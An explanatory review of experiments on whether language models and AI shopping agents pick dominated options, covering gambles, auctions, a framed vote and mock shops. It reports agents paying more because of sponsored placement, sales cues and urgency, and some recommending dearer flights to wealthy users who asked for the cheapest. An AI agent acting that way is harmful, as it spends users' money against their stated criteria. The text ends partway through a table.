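In a 2026 experiment, a researcher sent 25,920 requests to Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. Most of the requests concerned 28 pairs of gambles in which neither dominated the other. In each pair, one gamble offered a good chance of a small prize and the other a small chance of a larger prize, much like an 80% chance of $10 against a 25% chance of $32. In separate conversations, each model chose between the two gambles and named a selling price for each. The researcher asked every question ten times at the lowest and highest reasoning settings, which control how much a model works before it answers.

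Psychologists gave people this task in the 1970s. People often choose the safer gamble but put a higher price on the riskier one, a pattern called preference reversal.

Because each answer came from a separate conversation, the researcher calculated how often a random choice and a random pair of prices would disagree. If *p* is the share of choices that go to the safer gamble and *q* is the share of price comparisons that favour it, the disagreement rate is

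*p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*q*.

For example, a model that chooses the safer gamble 80% of the time but prices it higher only 35% of the time has a disagreement rate of 0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.35, or 59%. The next table gives the averages for the four models when the probabilities appeared as decimals.

| | Lowest reasoning setting | Highest reasoning setting |
|---|---|---|
| Choice and prices disagree | 48.4% | 30.7% |
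| Safer gamble chosen, riskier one priced higher | 38.9% | 25.4% |
| Riskier gamble chosen, safer one priced higher | 9.5% | 5.3% |
| Least disagreement the answers allow | 34.2% | 27.1% |

A model that tossed a coin for every answer would have a disagreement rate of 50%, so the first row alone could reflect random answers. The last row shows the difference between *p* and *q*, which is the disagreement that would remain if we matched each model's choices and prices as favourably as possible. This difference would be about zero for a model that tossed coins, so the last row rules out random answers.

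None of these answers is dominated on its own, but a series of trades based on them can be. Suppose a model prefers the safer of two gambles but prices it at $7 and the riskier one at $9. If it owns the riskier gamble, it will swap it for the safer one and sell that for $7. If it is also willing to buy at the price it would sell for, it will then pay $9 to get the riskier gamble back. It ends up with the gamble it started with and $2 less.

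The experiment also included eight pairs in which one gamble plainly dominated the other, and the models' choices and prices seldom disagreed on these. Strictly, this doesn't measure how often the models chose the dominated gamble, because a model that chose the worse gamble and priced it higher would also be consistent. It is much more likely, though, that the models chose the better gamble and priced it higher.

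*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) tested dominance more directly. Twelve models chose between investments described by their expected return and standard deviation, a measure of how widely the returns vary. The models had to answer with a single letter, so they couldn't write out their reasoning first. They almost always rejected an investment that had a lower expected return and more risk than another. Such an investment is dominated only for someone who doesn't enjoy risk, but all twelve models were risk-averse.

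Dominated investments still affected the models' preferences. A model gives each possible answer an internal score, *u*, and the odds that it answers A instead of B are

e^((*u*_A − *u*_B)/*τ*),

where *τ* is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the answers are. Adding a third investment that nobody should want ought to leave these odds unchanged. Buchanan and Foster found that it could shift them, as could moving an investment to a different place in the list. The models' rankings stayed fairly stable, so these shifts would change a choice only when a model was close to indifferent. The result resembles the decoy effect in shoppers.

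### The masked problems

The dominance was always obvious in both experiments, so neither could measure the effect of describing the options differently. Nobody appears to have published results from testing language models on the paired decisions, the marble problems or gambles built with Birnbaum's recipe.

The closest test is in *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026), which gives models a question that Tversky and Kahneman devised in 1981 to demonstrate narrow framing. In the original, people said whether they would drive 20 minutes to save $5 on an item that was either cheap or expensive. The new version shortens the drive to 5 minutes to allow for inflation. Neither answer is dominated, because a person can reasonably prefer either the time or the money. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) compares how reasoning and conversational models respond to different presentations of three basic choices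 between gambles.

It is hard to predict how models would do on the masked problems. Those that calculate averages should do well, at least when they can write out the calculation. But the twelve models that chose investments were risk-averse, and Rabin and Weizsäcker proved that a risk-averse narrow bracketer can choose a dominated combination if her risk aversion varies with the amounts. Success with transparent gambles is weak evidence about the masked problems, since people also do well with transparent gambles but make mistakes on masked ones.

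### Auctions with a best bid

In a game, the result of a choice depends on what other players do. A strategy is dominated if another strategy does at least as well whatever the others do, and better in at least one case.

Early language models were poor at choosing strategies in games. *STEER* (Raman, Amouyal and colleagues, 2024) divided rational choice into 64 skills and tested 14 models on 49 of them, with some games described in words and others in tables. The best model, GPT-4 Turbo, did slightly worse than guessing at picking the best reply to a known move, and barely better than guessing at eliminating dominated strategies one after another. Much stronger models have since replaced all 14.

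Auctions offer a cleaner test because in some of them one bid is best whatever the other bidders do. In a second-price auction, everyone submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Suppose the item is worth $30 to one bidder. Her profit depends on her own bid and the highest rival bid.

| Highest rival bid | Profit if she bids $25 | Profit if she bids $30 | Profit if she bids $35 |
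|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| $27 | $0 | $3 | $3 |
| $33 | $0 | $0 | −$3 |
| $40 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Her bid determines whether she wins, and her rivals' bids determine what she pays. She may miss a profitable purchase if she bids less than $30, or win at a loss if she bids more. Bidding exactly $30 is therefore a dominant strategy, and every other bid is dominated. Fear of regret can't justify a different bid, because no other bid ever earns her more.

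Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, ran this auction with three bidders, each given a random value from $0 to $49. They chose four older models that still made mistakes. All four bid too low on average, whereas people in laboratory auctions tend to bid too high.

| Model | Average shortfall, sealed bid | Average shortfall, rising price |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $0.50 | $0.10 |
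| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $1.60 | $1.20 |
| GPT-4o | $3.30 | $0.50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | $5.30 | $0.30 |

The last column comes from a version in which the price rises in small steps and each bidder decides at every step whether to stay. The last remaining bidder pays the price at which the second-last dropped out, so the rules for winning and paying are effectively the same. The best strategy is to stay until the price reaches the item's value, and a bidder can see at each step that staying is safe. This version changes the bidders' decisions as well as their description, so the improvement is not purely an effect of the description.

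The models wrote a short plan before each bid. Most often they planned to bid just below the item's value to keep a profit margin, which makes sense in a first-price auction, where the winner pays her own bid. GPT-4o planned to bid below its value in 66% of first-price auctions, 68% of second-price auctions and 60% of auctions where the winner paid the third-highest bid. It seems to have used the same rule of thumb regardless of how the price was set.

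### Which descriptions helped

Zhu and colleagues then kept the sealed bid and changed only the text that came with it. The next table shows ten of the twenty changes they tried, with the average distance between a bid and the item's value. The starting figures differ slightly because the experimenters used several comparison groups.

| Change to the text | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff Tree: sets out what happens if you win and if you lose | $3.20 | $1.29 |
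| Payoff Safety: explains that your bid decides whether you win, not what you pay | $3.20 | $1.95 |
| Asks you to consider the worst case for each bid | $3.24 | $3.07 |
| Calls the highest rival bid your "price to win" | $3.20 | $3.55 |
| Asks what the other bidders will do | $3.16 | $3.93 |
| Describes every result as a gain | $3.13 | $3.06 |
| Gives you money first and describes results as losses from it | $3.13 | $3.73 |
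| Gives you money first and deducts the payment from it | $3.13 | $4.00 |
| Splits each result into a gain and a loss | $3.13 | $3.68 |
| Compares your selling price with your buying price | $3.13 | $2.46 |

The Payoff Tree and Payoff Safety texts reduced the average error for all four models. Each result by itself is unlikely to be due to chance, but the evidence is weaker once we account for the twenty changes tested.

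The last five rows show rewordings of gains and losses, none of which had a reliable effect on bids. This makes sense if the models' main problem was failing to see why an honest bid is safe. That reason appeared in the two successful texts, but calling a payment a loss doesn't help a bidder work out which bid is best.

Telling models what to think about didn't always improve their bids. When Zhu and colleagues asked for the worst case, the share of plans that mentioned it rose from 2% to 43%, but the bids hardly changed. Asking models to predict their rivals' behaviour made all four models bid worse, probably because it drew their attention to something that doesn't affect the best bid. The Payoff Safety text improved bids, although none of the 600 plans written after it repeated its main point. So the plans are a poor guide to whether a description has improved the bids.

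The experimenters found a similar pattern in a school-matching task based on deferred acceptance, the procedure used in Hungarian university admissions. Ranking schools honestly is a dominant strategy, and each prompt included the student's true ranking, so the model only had to copy it. The models still put 4.2% of school pairs in the wrong order. Setting out the possible results reduced this error rate to 1.7%, and explaining that a rejection only sends the application to the next school reduced it to 0.2%. Asking the models to think one rejection ahead raised the error rate to 7.8%. Most of the gain-loss rewordings also made the rankings worse.

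### A wording that misled a stronger model

Zhu and colleagues also tested GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in the sealed-bid auction. Under the standard description, their bids differed from the item's value by only 3 cents on average, so there was little room for the helpful texts to improve them.

The "price to win" wording, by contrast, made some models less accurate. It restated the second-price rule by telling bidders that the highest bid from any other player would set their price to win, and that anyone who bid more would win and pay that price. Claude Sonnet 5 had bid exactly its value under the standard description, but its average error with the new wording was $8.70. Gemini 2.5 Flash's error rose from $0.12 to $2.24, while the two GPT-5 models remained accurate.

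Most of Claude Sonnet 5's mistakes came from working out the best bid for the wrong kind of auction. In 145 plans, it calculated the best bid for an auction in which the winner pays her own bid. With *n* bidders, that bid is (*n* − 1)/*n* of the item's value, or two-thirds with three bidders. In a second-price auction against two rivals who bid their true values, bidding two-thirds of the value reduces expected profit by about 26%.

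The "price to win" wording omits the phrase "second-highest bid". Perhaps Claude Sonnet 5 normally recognised the auction from that phrase and recalled the answer, so it made mistakes when the phrase was missing. Economists had developed this kind of description to help people see that honest bidding is safe, but a description that seems clear to its designer may confuse the chooser. Birnbaum had a similar surprise when he showed people their chance of winning each prize or more, which proved that one gamble dominated the other but made people choose the dominated one more often.

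### A vote in which one option is always safe

Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, gave 82 models two descriptions of a life-or-death vote. Each model answered each description 20 times and had no contact with the others.

| | Fewer than half choose B | More than half choose B |
|---|---|---|
| Voter chooses A | survives | survives |
| Voter chooses B | dies | survives |

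The first description says outright that anyone who chooses A will survive, and that anyone who chooses B will die if fewer than half choose B. The second says that if more than half choose A, those who chose B will die, and that if more than half choose B, everyone will survive. Models chose B in 4.3% of answers to the first description and 68.8% of answers to the second, counting refusals as answers. Excluding refusals, the shares are 4.5% and 76.5%.

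The two descriptions match except when exactly half choose B. People who chose B then survive under the first description, but the second doesn't cover this case. The second also leaves readers to infer that people who choose A survive when A wins the vote, which hides the feature that makes A safe.

B is dominated for a voter who cares only about her own survival, because A keeps her alive whatever the others do. If the models had that aim, changing the description changed how often they chose the dominated option by 64.5 percentage points.

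A voter who cares about other people has a harder problem. Suppose there are 101 voters and exactly 50 of the others have chosen B. If she chooses A, those 50 people die, and if she chooses B, everyone lives. If only 30 others have chosen B, her vote can't save them, and she would die too if she chose B. If 70 others have chosen B, everyone lives whichever option she chooses. So neither option dominates the other for her. If she values every life equally, she should choose B when 50 times the chance that her vote is decisive exceeds the chance that B will lose even with her vote.

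The wording can also give this voter useful information. If she thinks everyone has read the same description, she might expect more people to choose B when it emphasises everyone's survival. That could be a good reason for her to choose B too, whereas a purely self-interested voter would have no reason to care how others vote. The study shows that wording had a very large effect, but it doesn't show that the models chose an option that was dominated by their own standards, because the prompts don't say whose survival the model should value.

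Model families differed widely. The three Mistral models never chose B after the first description and always did after the second, while the share of B answers from the three DeepSeek models rose only from 25% to 35%. Wang and Zhang also split the answers by whether the model's thinking mode was on.

| | B after first description | B after second description | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking off | 5.4% | 81.1% | 75.7 points |
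| Thinking on | 0.3% | 25.4% | 25.1 points |

Thinking may make models less sensitive to the wording, but the two rows contain different mixes of models, so other differences between the models could explain the gap. The study also used only one pair of descriptions. Wang and Zhang set the temperature close to zero, so each model's 20 answers were probably nearly identical and provide less evidence than 20 independent answers would.

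### Consistent choices can still be dominated

Some economists test whether a model's choices are consistent with one another. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, had GPT make a series of spending decisions and found that it was more consistent than people who did the same task. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, repeated the earlier study's risk task with four models. In each of 25 rounds, a model divided 100 points between two accounts that converted points into money at different rates. Each account had a 50% chance of being the one that paid.

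They scored the choices from 0 to 1. A score of 1 means some fixed set of preferences could explain every choice, and 0.95 means roughly that the contradictions would disappear if we ignored differences worth up to 5% of the budget. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 both averaged 1.000, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 0.980, and Llama-3.1-8B averaged 0.953. In comparable experiments, people average between 0.881 and 0.980.

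A perfect score doesn't rule out dominated choices. *Violations of first-order stochastic dominance* (Williams, 2023) gives an example in which a buyer has 12 to spend on two assets. Asset X costs 0.4 per unit and pays $1 per unit if a coin lands heads, and asset Y costs 0.6 per unit and pays $1 per unit if it lands tails. Suppose she spends the whole 12 on 7.5 units of X and 15 of Y. This choice is dominated because reversing the quantities would give her the same chances of the same amounts for only 10.5, and she could spend the remaining 1.5 on more of either asset.

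Now suppose she always spends her whole budget on Y, whatever the prices. Her choices never contradict one another, because someone who cared only about money paid on tails would choose the same way, so she scores a perfect 1. But at these prices she gets an even chance of $20 or nothing, when the same budget spent on X would give her an even chance of $30 or nothing.

Tests of transitivity also can't show whether a model avoids dominated options. They check only that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C, so a person who always preferred the smaller of two sums of money would pass. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, found that ten versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 mostly ranked gambles transitively.

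Researchers could check for dominance in the spending data they already have. Williams proved that when two outcomes are equally likely and one asset is cheaper, a choice on the budget line is dominated exactly when it includes less of the cheaper asset than of the other. In one task with students, 263 of the 1,960 choices that could have been dominated were dominated (about 13%). Most of these students violated dominance only slightly, and fewer than 1% of the choices were serious violations. Counting language models' dominated choices in the same way would show whether they make any despite their near-perfect consistency scores.

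## Do AI shopping agents pay more for the same product?

Someone who asks an AI agent to buy a kettle expects it to choose a $40 listing over an identical one at $46. Researchers have built mock shops to test whether agents do this and what sellers can add to a page to make agents pay more. Some of these experiments include dominated options, but in others the products themselves differ, so an agent may have a good reason to choose the more expensive one.

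### One better listing among eight

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, gave agents a screenshot of a shop page with eight listings in two rows of four. They asked each agent to choose a good product for a typical person and explain its choice. In some tests, the listings were identical except that one cost 1%, 5% or 10% less. In another, the only difference was that one listing had an average rating 0.1 stars higher. The other seven listings were dominated, so an agent choosing at random would have picked a dominated listing 87.5% of the time. The table shows how often agents chose one.

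| Model | One listing 1% cheaper | One listing 5% cheaper | One listing 10% cheaper | One rating 0.1 higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 63.7% | 36.8% | 32.5% | 57.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 21.0% | 6.5% | 1.2% | 6.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.5% | 1.8% | 0.0% | 28.7% |
| GPT-4o | 25.8% | 5.6% | 6.8% | 71.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.3% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 15.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.8% | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
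| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Newer models mostly did better, although Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose the higher-rated listing much more often than the version before it. The agents could see all eight listings at once, so these violation rates are for a transparent form of the choice. The experiment had no masked form for comparison.

Most of the mistakes cost little, since a 1% discount on a $40 kettle is 40 cents. When all eight prices varied at random by about 30 cents, GPT-4.1 failed to choose the cheapest listing 12.6% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 failed 8.3% of the time, but the next cheapest listing may have cost only a few cents more.

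In some failures, the agent explained its choice as if all the listings were identical. In others, it noticed the cheapest listing but rejected it, either because it preferred the "standard" price or because it assumed the lower price was a display error or an outdated listing. Allouah and colleagues left out reasoning models, partly because shoppers would have to wait longer for an answer.

### What the top of the page is worth

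Allouah and colleagues also ran trials with eight different products of the same type. They shuffled the products' positions and randomly varied their prices, ratings, numbers of reviews and labels. They used the agents' choices to estimate a score, *U*, for each product, such that an agent's chance of choosing a product is e^*U* divided by the sum of e^*U* over all eight. Their estimates imply that if eight products were equally attractive apart from their position, GPT-4.1 would choose the one in the top left corner 37% of the time and the one in the bottom right corner 4% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 preferred the middle of the top row.

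The same estimates show how much more a seller could charge for a product in the top row without losing sales. If the top row adds *b* to the score and the score falls by *c* for each unit increase in the logarithm of the price, the seller can multiply the price by

e^(*b*/*c*).

For Claude Sonnet 4 in September 2025, *b* was 1.250 and *c* was 1.740, so the seller could charge about 2.05 times as much. The next table applies this formula to the ordinary instructions and to two altered versions, one that told the agent not to be influenced by position and another that added that the user was price sensitive.

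| Model | Ordinary instructions | Ignore position | Ignore position, user is price sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +105% | +80% | +11% |
| GPT-4.1 | +97% | +75% | +7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +40% | +23% | −3% |

Telling agents to ignore position left most of the effect in place for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, and more than half of it for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Mentioning price sensitivity nearly removed the premium, mainly because the agents then gave price three to six times as much weight. The premium can also change while the shop stays the same. Gemini 2.5 Flash's premium under the ordinary instructions had been only 17% in August.

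Position still mattered when the agents received the products as a plain text list, so misreading the screenshot can't be the only cause. Claude Sonnet 4 was about seven times as likely to choose a product at the top of the list as at the bottom.

These premiums don't apply to identical products. If they did, Claude Sonnet 4 would have chosen a listing with a 10% discount only about one time in seven, but it did so every time. Position seems to matter most when products differ in several ways and none is clearly best. An agent that pays more for a product in the top row may therefore be making a poor choice, but not necessarily a dominated one.

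### Putting a price on a sentence

Sellers can't always choose where a product appears, but they do write its description. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured how much more an agent will pay for a product because of one added sentence, which they call a cue. Their audit covers 113,472 trials with seven models, using six pairs of headphones and six pairs of coffee machines. It works as follows:

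1. Take two products with the same price, star rating, number of ratings and specifications. Only their names and the wording of their neutral descriptions differ.
2. Add the cue to one product's description.
3. Raise that product's price by 0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 12, 18 and 26%, keeping the other price fixed.
4. At each price, ask the model 24 times which product it would recommend. It must reply with only "Left" or "Right".
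5. Find the price increase at which the model chooses the product with the cue half the time.

The result is the cue's price-equivalent. If *S*(*g*) is the share of choices that go to the product with the cue when it costs *g* per cent more, then

price-equivalent = the smallest *g* for which *S*(*g*) ≤ ½.

The halfway point usually falls between two tested prices, so Buecheler and colleagues estimate it by drawing a straight line between them. For example, if the share were 60% at a 12% increase and 40% at an 18% increase, the price-equivalent would be 15%.

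Each product carried the cue in half the trials and appeared first in half, because a model's tendency to pick a certain brand or the first option could otherwise look like an effect of the cue. But this balancing also means that a model that always picks the first option will choose the product with the cue exactly half the time, which looks the same as indifference to the cue.

In the audit, six of the cue conditions have price-equivalents for headphones that range from 1.6% to 21.4%. A test that used only equal prices would miss these differences, because at equal prices GPT-4o chose the product with the cue at least 95% of the time in all six conditions.

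| Cue | Chosen at equal prices | Price-equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| "Only a few left in stock." | 95% | 1.6% |
| "Each unit has a printed serial number on the housing." | 99% | 2.0% |
| Best-seller with over 10,000 customers, against a neutral sentence of similar length | at least 95% | 10.6% |
| Best-seller with over 10,000 customers | 100% | 12.9% |
| "Recommended by audio experts." | 100% | 19.8% |
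| Number one best-seller with over 100,000 customers | 100% | 21.4% |

When prices were equal, GPT-4o almost always chose the product with the serial number because nothing else distinguished the products, but a price difference of about 2% canceled that advantage. The 10,000-customer claim offset a price difference of about $17 on $130 headphones.

Several controls suggest that the sentence's meaning mattered more than its presence. One neutral sentence compared with another had a price-equivalent of only 0.9%. An empty compliment, "A product that people love", was worth 1.1%. For coffee machines, a recommendation from coffee experts was worth 21.6%, but one from audio experts only 1.9%.

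An agent can have a good reason to pay more for a best-seller. A product that many people have bought may be more reliable than its specifications show, and an expert may have noticed something the specifications leave out. If the claim gives the buyer a reason to expect a better product, the more expensive one is not dominated. Whether 21% is too much depends on how much the buyer should trust the claim, and we can't tell that from the experiment.

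### The same facts in different words

Buecheler and colleagues also tested sentences that state the same fact in different ways. One product's description included "9 out of 10 buyers keep it", and the other's included "1 out of 10 buyers returns it". If every buyer either keeps or returns the product, both have a 10% return rate. The products also have the same rating and specifications, so the more expensive one is dominated.

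GPT-4o nevertheless had a price-equivalent of 22.3% for the "keep it" wording on headphones, which means it would recommend a $130 pair with that wording half the time even if the pair cost about $29 more. For coffee machines, it chose the "keep it" product more than half the time even at the largest price increase tested, 26%.

GPT-4o responded when one version described a success and the other a failure, but other rewordings had almost no effect. It was indifferent between "25% of shoppers" and "1 in 4 shoppers", and between a rating of 4.8 out of 5 and one of 9.6 out of 10.

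To see how models treat price alone, Buecheler and colleagues offered them two identical products at different prices, without cues. The share choosing the more expensive one is the violation rate when the dominance is easy to see. The next table compares this rate with the results for the "keep it" wording on headphones. Jev is a model that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text, and they audited it separately from the other seven models.

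| Model | Chose the dearer of two identical products at +10% | Chose "keep it" at equal prices | Price-equivalent of "keep it" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 72% | 22.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18% | 74% | 9.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1% | 77% | 7.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 35% | 83% | 1.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 50% | 0.0% |
| Jev | 0% | 50% | 0.0% |
| Nova Micro | 44% | 97% | over 110% |

GPT-4o almost never paid 10% more for an identical product when there were no cues. When the two return-rate sentences were added, it chose the more expensive product at least half the time at every price increase up to 18%. That is a description effect of roughly 50 percentage points or more, similar to the effect for people choosing between G+ and G−. The comparison is imperfect because the products with return-rate sentences also had different names, while the products without cues were identical. A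 closer control would have put the same return-rate sentence on both products.

Nova Micro's result has a different explanation. It chose the dearer of two identical products 44% of the time even when the difference was 80%, so it was mostly ignoring price. In general, a model's price-equivalent combines two things. Suppose the share choosing the cue rises with *d* − *kg*, where *d* is the cue's attraction and *k* is the model's sensitivity to price, and equals one half when *d* − *kg* is zero. The price-equivalent is then

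*d*/*k*.

A model half as sensitive to price will therefore have twice the price-equivalent for the same cue effect, so Buecheler and colleagues warn against ranking models by price-equivalent alone.

The wording may still affect Llama 3.3 70B and Jev, despite their zeros, but too weakly to overcome a preference for the first option. At equal prices without cues, every model almost always took the first option, and Jev continued to do so with the return-rate sentences. This preference can itself lead to dominated choices. GPT-4o mini would take the first of two identical products more than half the time until that product cost about 14% more, while for GPT-4o the threshold was 1%.

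The figures for the two Claude models are also very uncertain because the audit used only six pairs of headphones. The plausible range is 1.2–14.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 1.3–26% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The result for GPT-4o held when Buecheler and colleagues asked for its recommendation in four different ways, though the price-equivalent of "keep it" varied from 14.0% to 19.3%.

In a smaller test, Buecheler and colleagues had a model rewrite one product's whole description twelve times without changing its facts or sales claims. GPT-4o's price-equivalent ranged from 2.3% to 8.0% across the versions, so rewording alone can change how much an agent is willing to pay.

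The models had to answer with one word, so they couldn't compare the return rates in writing. Agents that can work through the comparison might notice that the two sentences give the same rate. A separate objection is that a seller's choice of words may itself be informative.

### Are agents easier to influence than people?

Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, gave agents and people the same 50 pairs of real products. The products in each pair were from the same category, with prices within 50% of each other and ratings within 10 points out of 100. Some pages included a nudge, such as a best-seller claim, a recommendation from the review site Wirecutter or a buy-one-get-one-free offer. The agents opened both product pages and put the one they judged better in the cart. Thirty people recruited online each made 50 choices.

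The 17 models were GPT-5, GPT-4.1 and their mini and nano versions, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, o3, o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and Scout, and DeepSeek-R1. The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to a product's chance of being chosen, for people and for five of the models.

| Chooser | Seen first | Higher rated | Cheaper | Nudged |
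|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | +4.0 | +5.0 | +9.4 | +9.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −9.2 | +46.7 | +32.5 | +37.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −2.0 | +48.8 | +33.8 | +31.2 |
| GPT-5 | +16.7 | +61.8 | +24.5 | +13.4 |
| o3 | +13.4 | +77.6 | +15.2 | +7.7 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | +88.8 | +2.9 | −0.9 | +0.5 |

Cherep and colleagues conclude that agents are more susceptible than people on every dimension they measured. The effects, averaged over the four features, were about 7 points for people and 13 to 31 points for the models. But this average counts a preference for cheaper and better-rated products as susceptibility, and users often want an agent to have that preference. People may also have followed their own tastes, which an agent told to find the "best" product doesn't have.

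The nudges are a fairer test. Eight of the 17 models responded to them more strongly than people did, and the other nine responded less strongly. Nudges had much larger effects when Cherep and colleagues gave the two products the same rating and price, reaching 53 points for GPT-5 and 62 for GPT-4o. People were not tested in that version, so they might have responded more strongly too.

Few of these choices can be called dominated, because the products differed and a free second item or a no-returns policy changes the offer. The clearest failure is GPT-4.1 Nano's tendency to choose whichever product it saw first, since the order of two browser tabs gives a buyer no information about the products.

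### Dearer flights for richer users

Agents can also choose differently because of what they know about the user. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) gave 13 agents access to the profiles or email inboxes of 32 invented users, half of them wealthy and half short of money. The agents recommended five options from a fixed list of 200 flights, health plans or doctoral programmes, and the researchers compared the average prices. The agents were four GPT models (GPT-5, its mini and nano versions, and GPT-5.5), Claude Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5, three Gemini Flash models (2.5, 3 and 3.1 Lite), and three sizes of Qwen3.5.

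Eight of the 13 agents recommended more expensive options to wealthy users in every area that gave usable results. Claude Opus 4.8 had the largest overall gaps, averaging $198 for flights and $284 a month for insurance. These figures combine several kinds of request, including some that asked for comfort or didn't mention price. A wealthy traveller who simply asks for a flight may well prefer a direct one in a better cabin, so the averages alone don't show that the agents chose badly.

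The agents' recommendations are harder to excuse when users asked for the *cheapest* flight. Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to the others, a difference of $208. The gap was about $20 for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All the users had the same flights to choose from and gave price as their only criterion, so by that criterion the more expensive flights were dominated, even if some were more comfortable. The agents rarely mentioned weighing price against anything else.

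Priyanshu and colleagues suspect that agents interpret "cheapest" relative to what the user can afford. Stating a limit of $200 nearly eliminated the gap for most of the capable models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Blocking the agents' access to financial details also narrowed the gap. Claude Opus 4.8's average gap for flights, across all kinds of request, fell from $198 to $4.

Here an agent paid more because the information about the user changed, which should have made no difference to the task. The flights' descriptions stayed the same, so this isn't a description effect as defined for gambles.

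### The newest models tested

By December 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all released stronger models than any tested in these studies. *CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) has the newest results, and the strongest model it tested was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers built nine mock marketplaces and gave agents shopping requests that each had exactly one best product. That product met every requirement and beat the other suitable products on every preference the user had stated, so buying any of the others was a dominated choice by the user's own criteria.

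Each marketplace had two versions with the same products and final prices. One was neutral, and the other used common sales techniques, including sponsored placement, biased rankings, urgent messages and charges that appeared only late in the purchase. Across five model families, agents bought the best product 78.6% of the time in the neutral version and 17.3% of the time in the version with sales techniques. For GPT-5.6 Sol at its low reasoning setting, the rate fell from 91.0% to 53.8%.

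The 61-point difference reflects more than description, because some techniques hid information or made the better product harder to reach. Placement alone had a large effect in one test, where Li and colleagues moved a worse product to a sponsored slot near the top of the results and changed nothing else about the products. Before the move, agents opened the worse product's page in 45 of 60 attempts and never bought it. After the move, they opened it in all 60 and bought it in 48.

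More reasoning helped in a shop with about 70 products for each task. With all the sales techniques in use, GPT-5.6 Sol bought the best product 51.7% of the time at the low reasoning setting and 90.0% at the high setting. But in a much larger shop with 2,112 products, even at the high setting, the model bought the best product in 90% of attempts in the neutral version and in none of 50 attempts in the version with sales techniques. In all 50, it stopped on the first of 88 pages and bought a product that met the requirements but was not the best available.

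## Why does wording change what a model chooses?

Longer reasoning helped GPT-5.6 Sol in a small shop but not in a large one. Researchers have offered four explanations for why models respond to how a choice is presented. Models may lack training in mathematical reasoning, or they may copy choices that people describe in text. They may estimate the chances correctly but not use the estimates when they choose. Or they may follow labels and placements instead of working out which option is best. Most of the experiments behind these explanations contain no dominated option, so they provide only indirect evidence about why a model would choose one.

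### Training in mathematical reasoning

In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik gave 20 models and 360 Americans three choices between gambles. None of the three choices included a dominated option.

| Option A | Option B |
|---|---|
| 33% chance of $100 | 34% chance of $96 |
| 80% chance of $5,000 | $3,500 for certain |
| 10% chance of $7 | 20% chance of $4 |

The researchers switched the order of the options, turned the gains into losses of the same size, and asked for an answer alone, with a one-sentence explanation, or with a short mathematical explanation. In some questions they replaced the stated odds with a list of 20 or 100 past results. This made 324 questions, and each model answered every question ten times.

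The seven best-known models split into two groups. The reasoning models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) mostly chose the option with the better average payoff, whatever the order. The models the researchers call conversational (GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) often changed their choice with the order and with the kind of explanation requested. The reasoning models' choices had a correlation of 0.86 to 1 with those of a chooser who always takes the better average, compared with below 0.5 for the conversational models and 0.14 for people.

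Ge and colleagues also report that the conversational models were highly sensitive to whether the options were gains or losses, while the reasoning models were not. This is weaker evidence about wording than it sounds, because winning $5,000 and losing $5,000 are different outcomes, not two descriptions of the same one. The researchers count a chooser as consistent if she switches options when the gains become losses. Someone who goes by averages switches, because she prefers an 80% chance of winning $5,000, worth $4,000 on average, to a certain $3,500, but prefers a certain loss of $3,500 to an 80% chance of losing $5,000. Someone who follows prospect theory switches in the opposite direction. Someone who takes the certain amount both times counts as inconsistent, although ordinary caution explains both choices. This may be why people did better on this measure than the conversational models.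 Changing the order is a cleaner test because the gambles stay the same.

To find out what separates the two groups, the researchers compared related open models, whose developers have published them for anyone to run. They summarised each model's choices with a formula in which the chance of choosing option A is

1/(1 + e^(−*β*(*u*_A − *u*_B))),

where *u* is the value the formula gives an option and *β* measures how reliably choices follow those values. A *β* near zero means that the choices look like coin tosses. At 1,000, the highest figure the researchers allowed, the model nearly always takes the option with the higher value.

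| Model | Stated odds: *β* for gains | Stated odds: *β* for losses | Past results: *β* for gains | Past results: *β* for losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, conversational | 57 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 2.45 |
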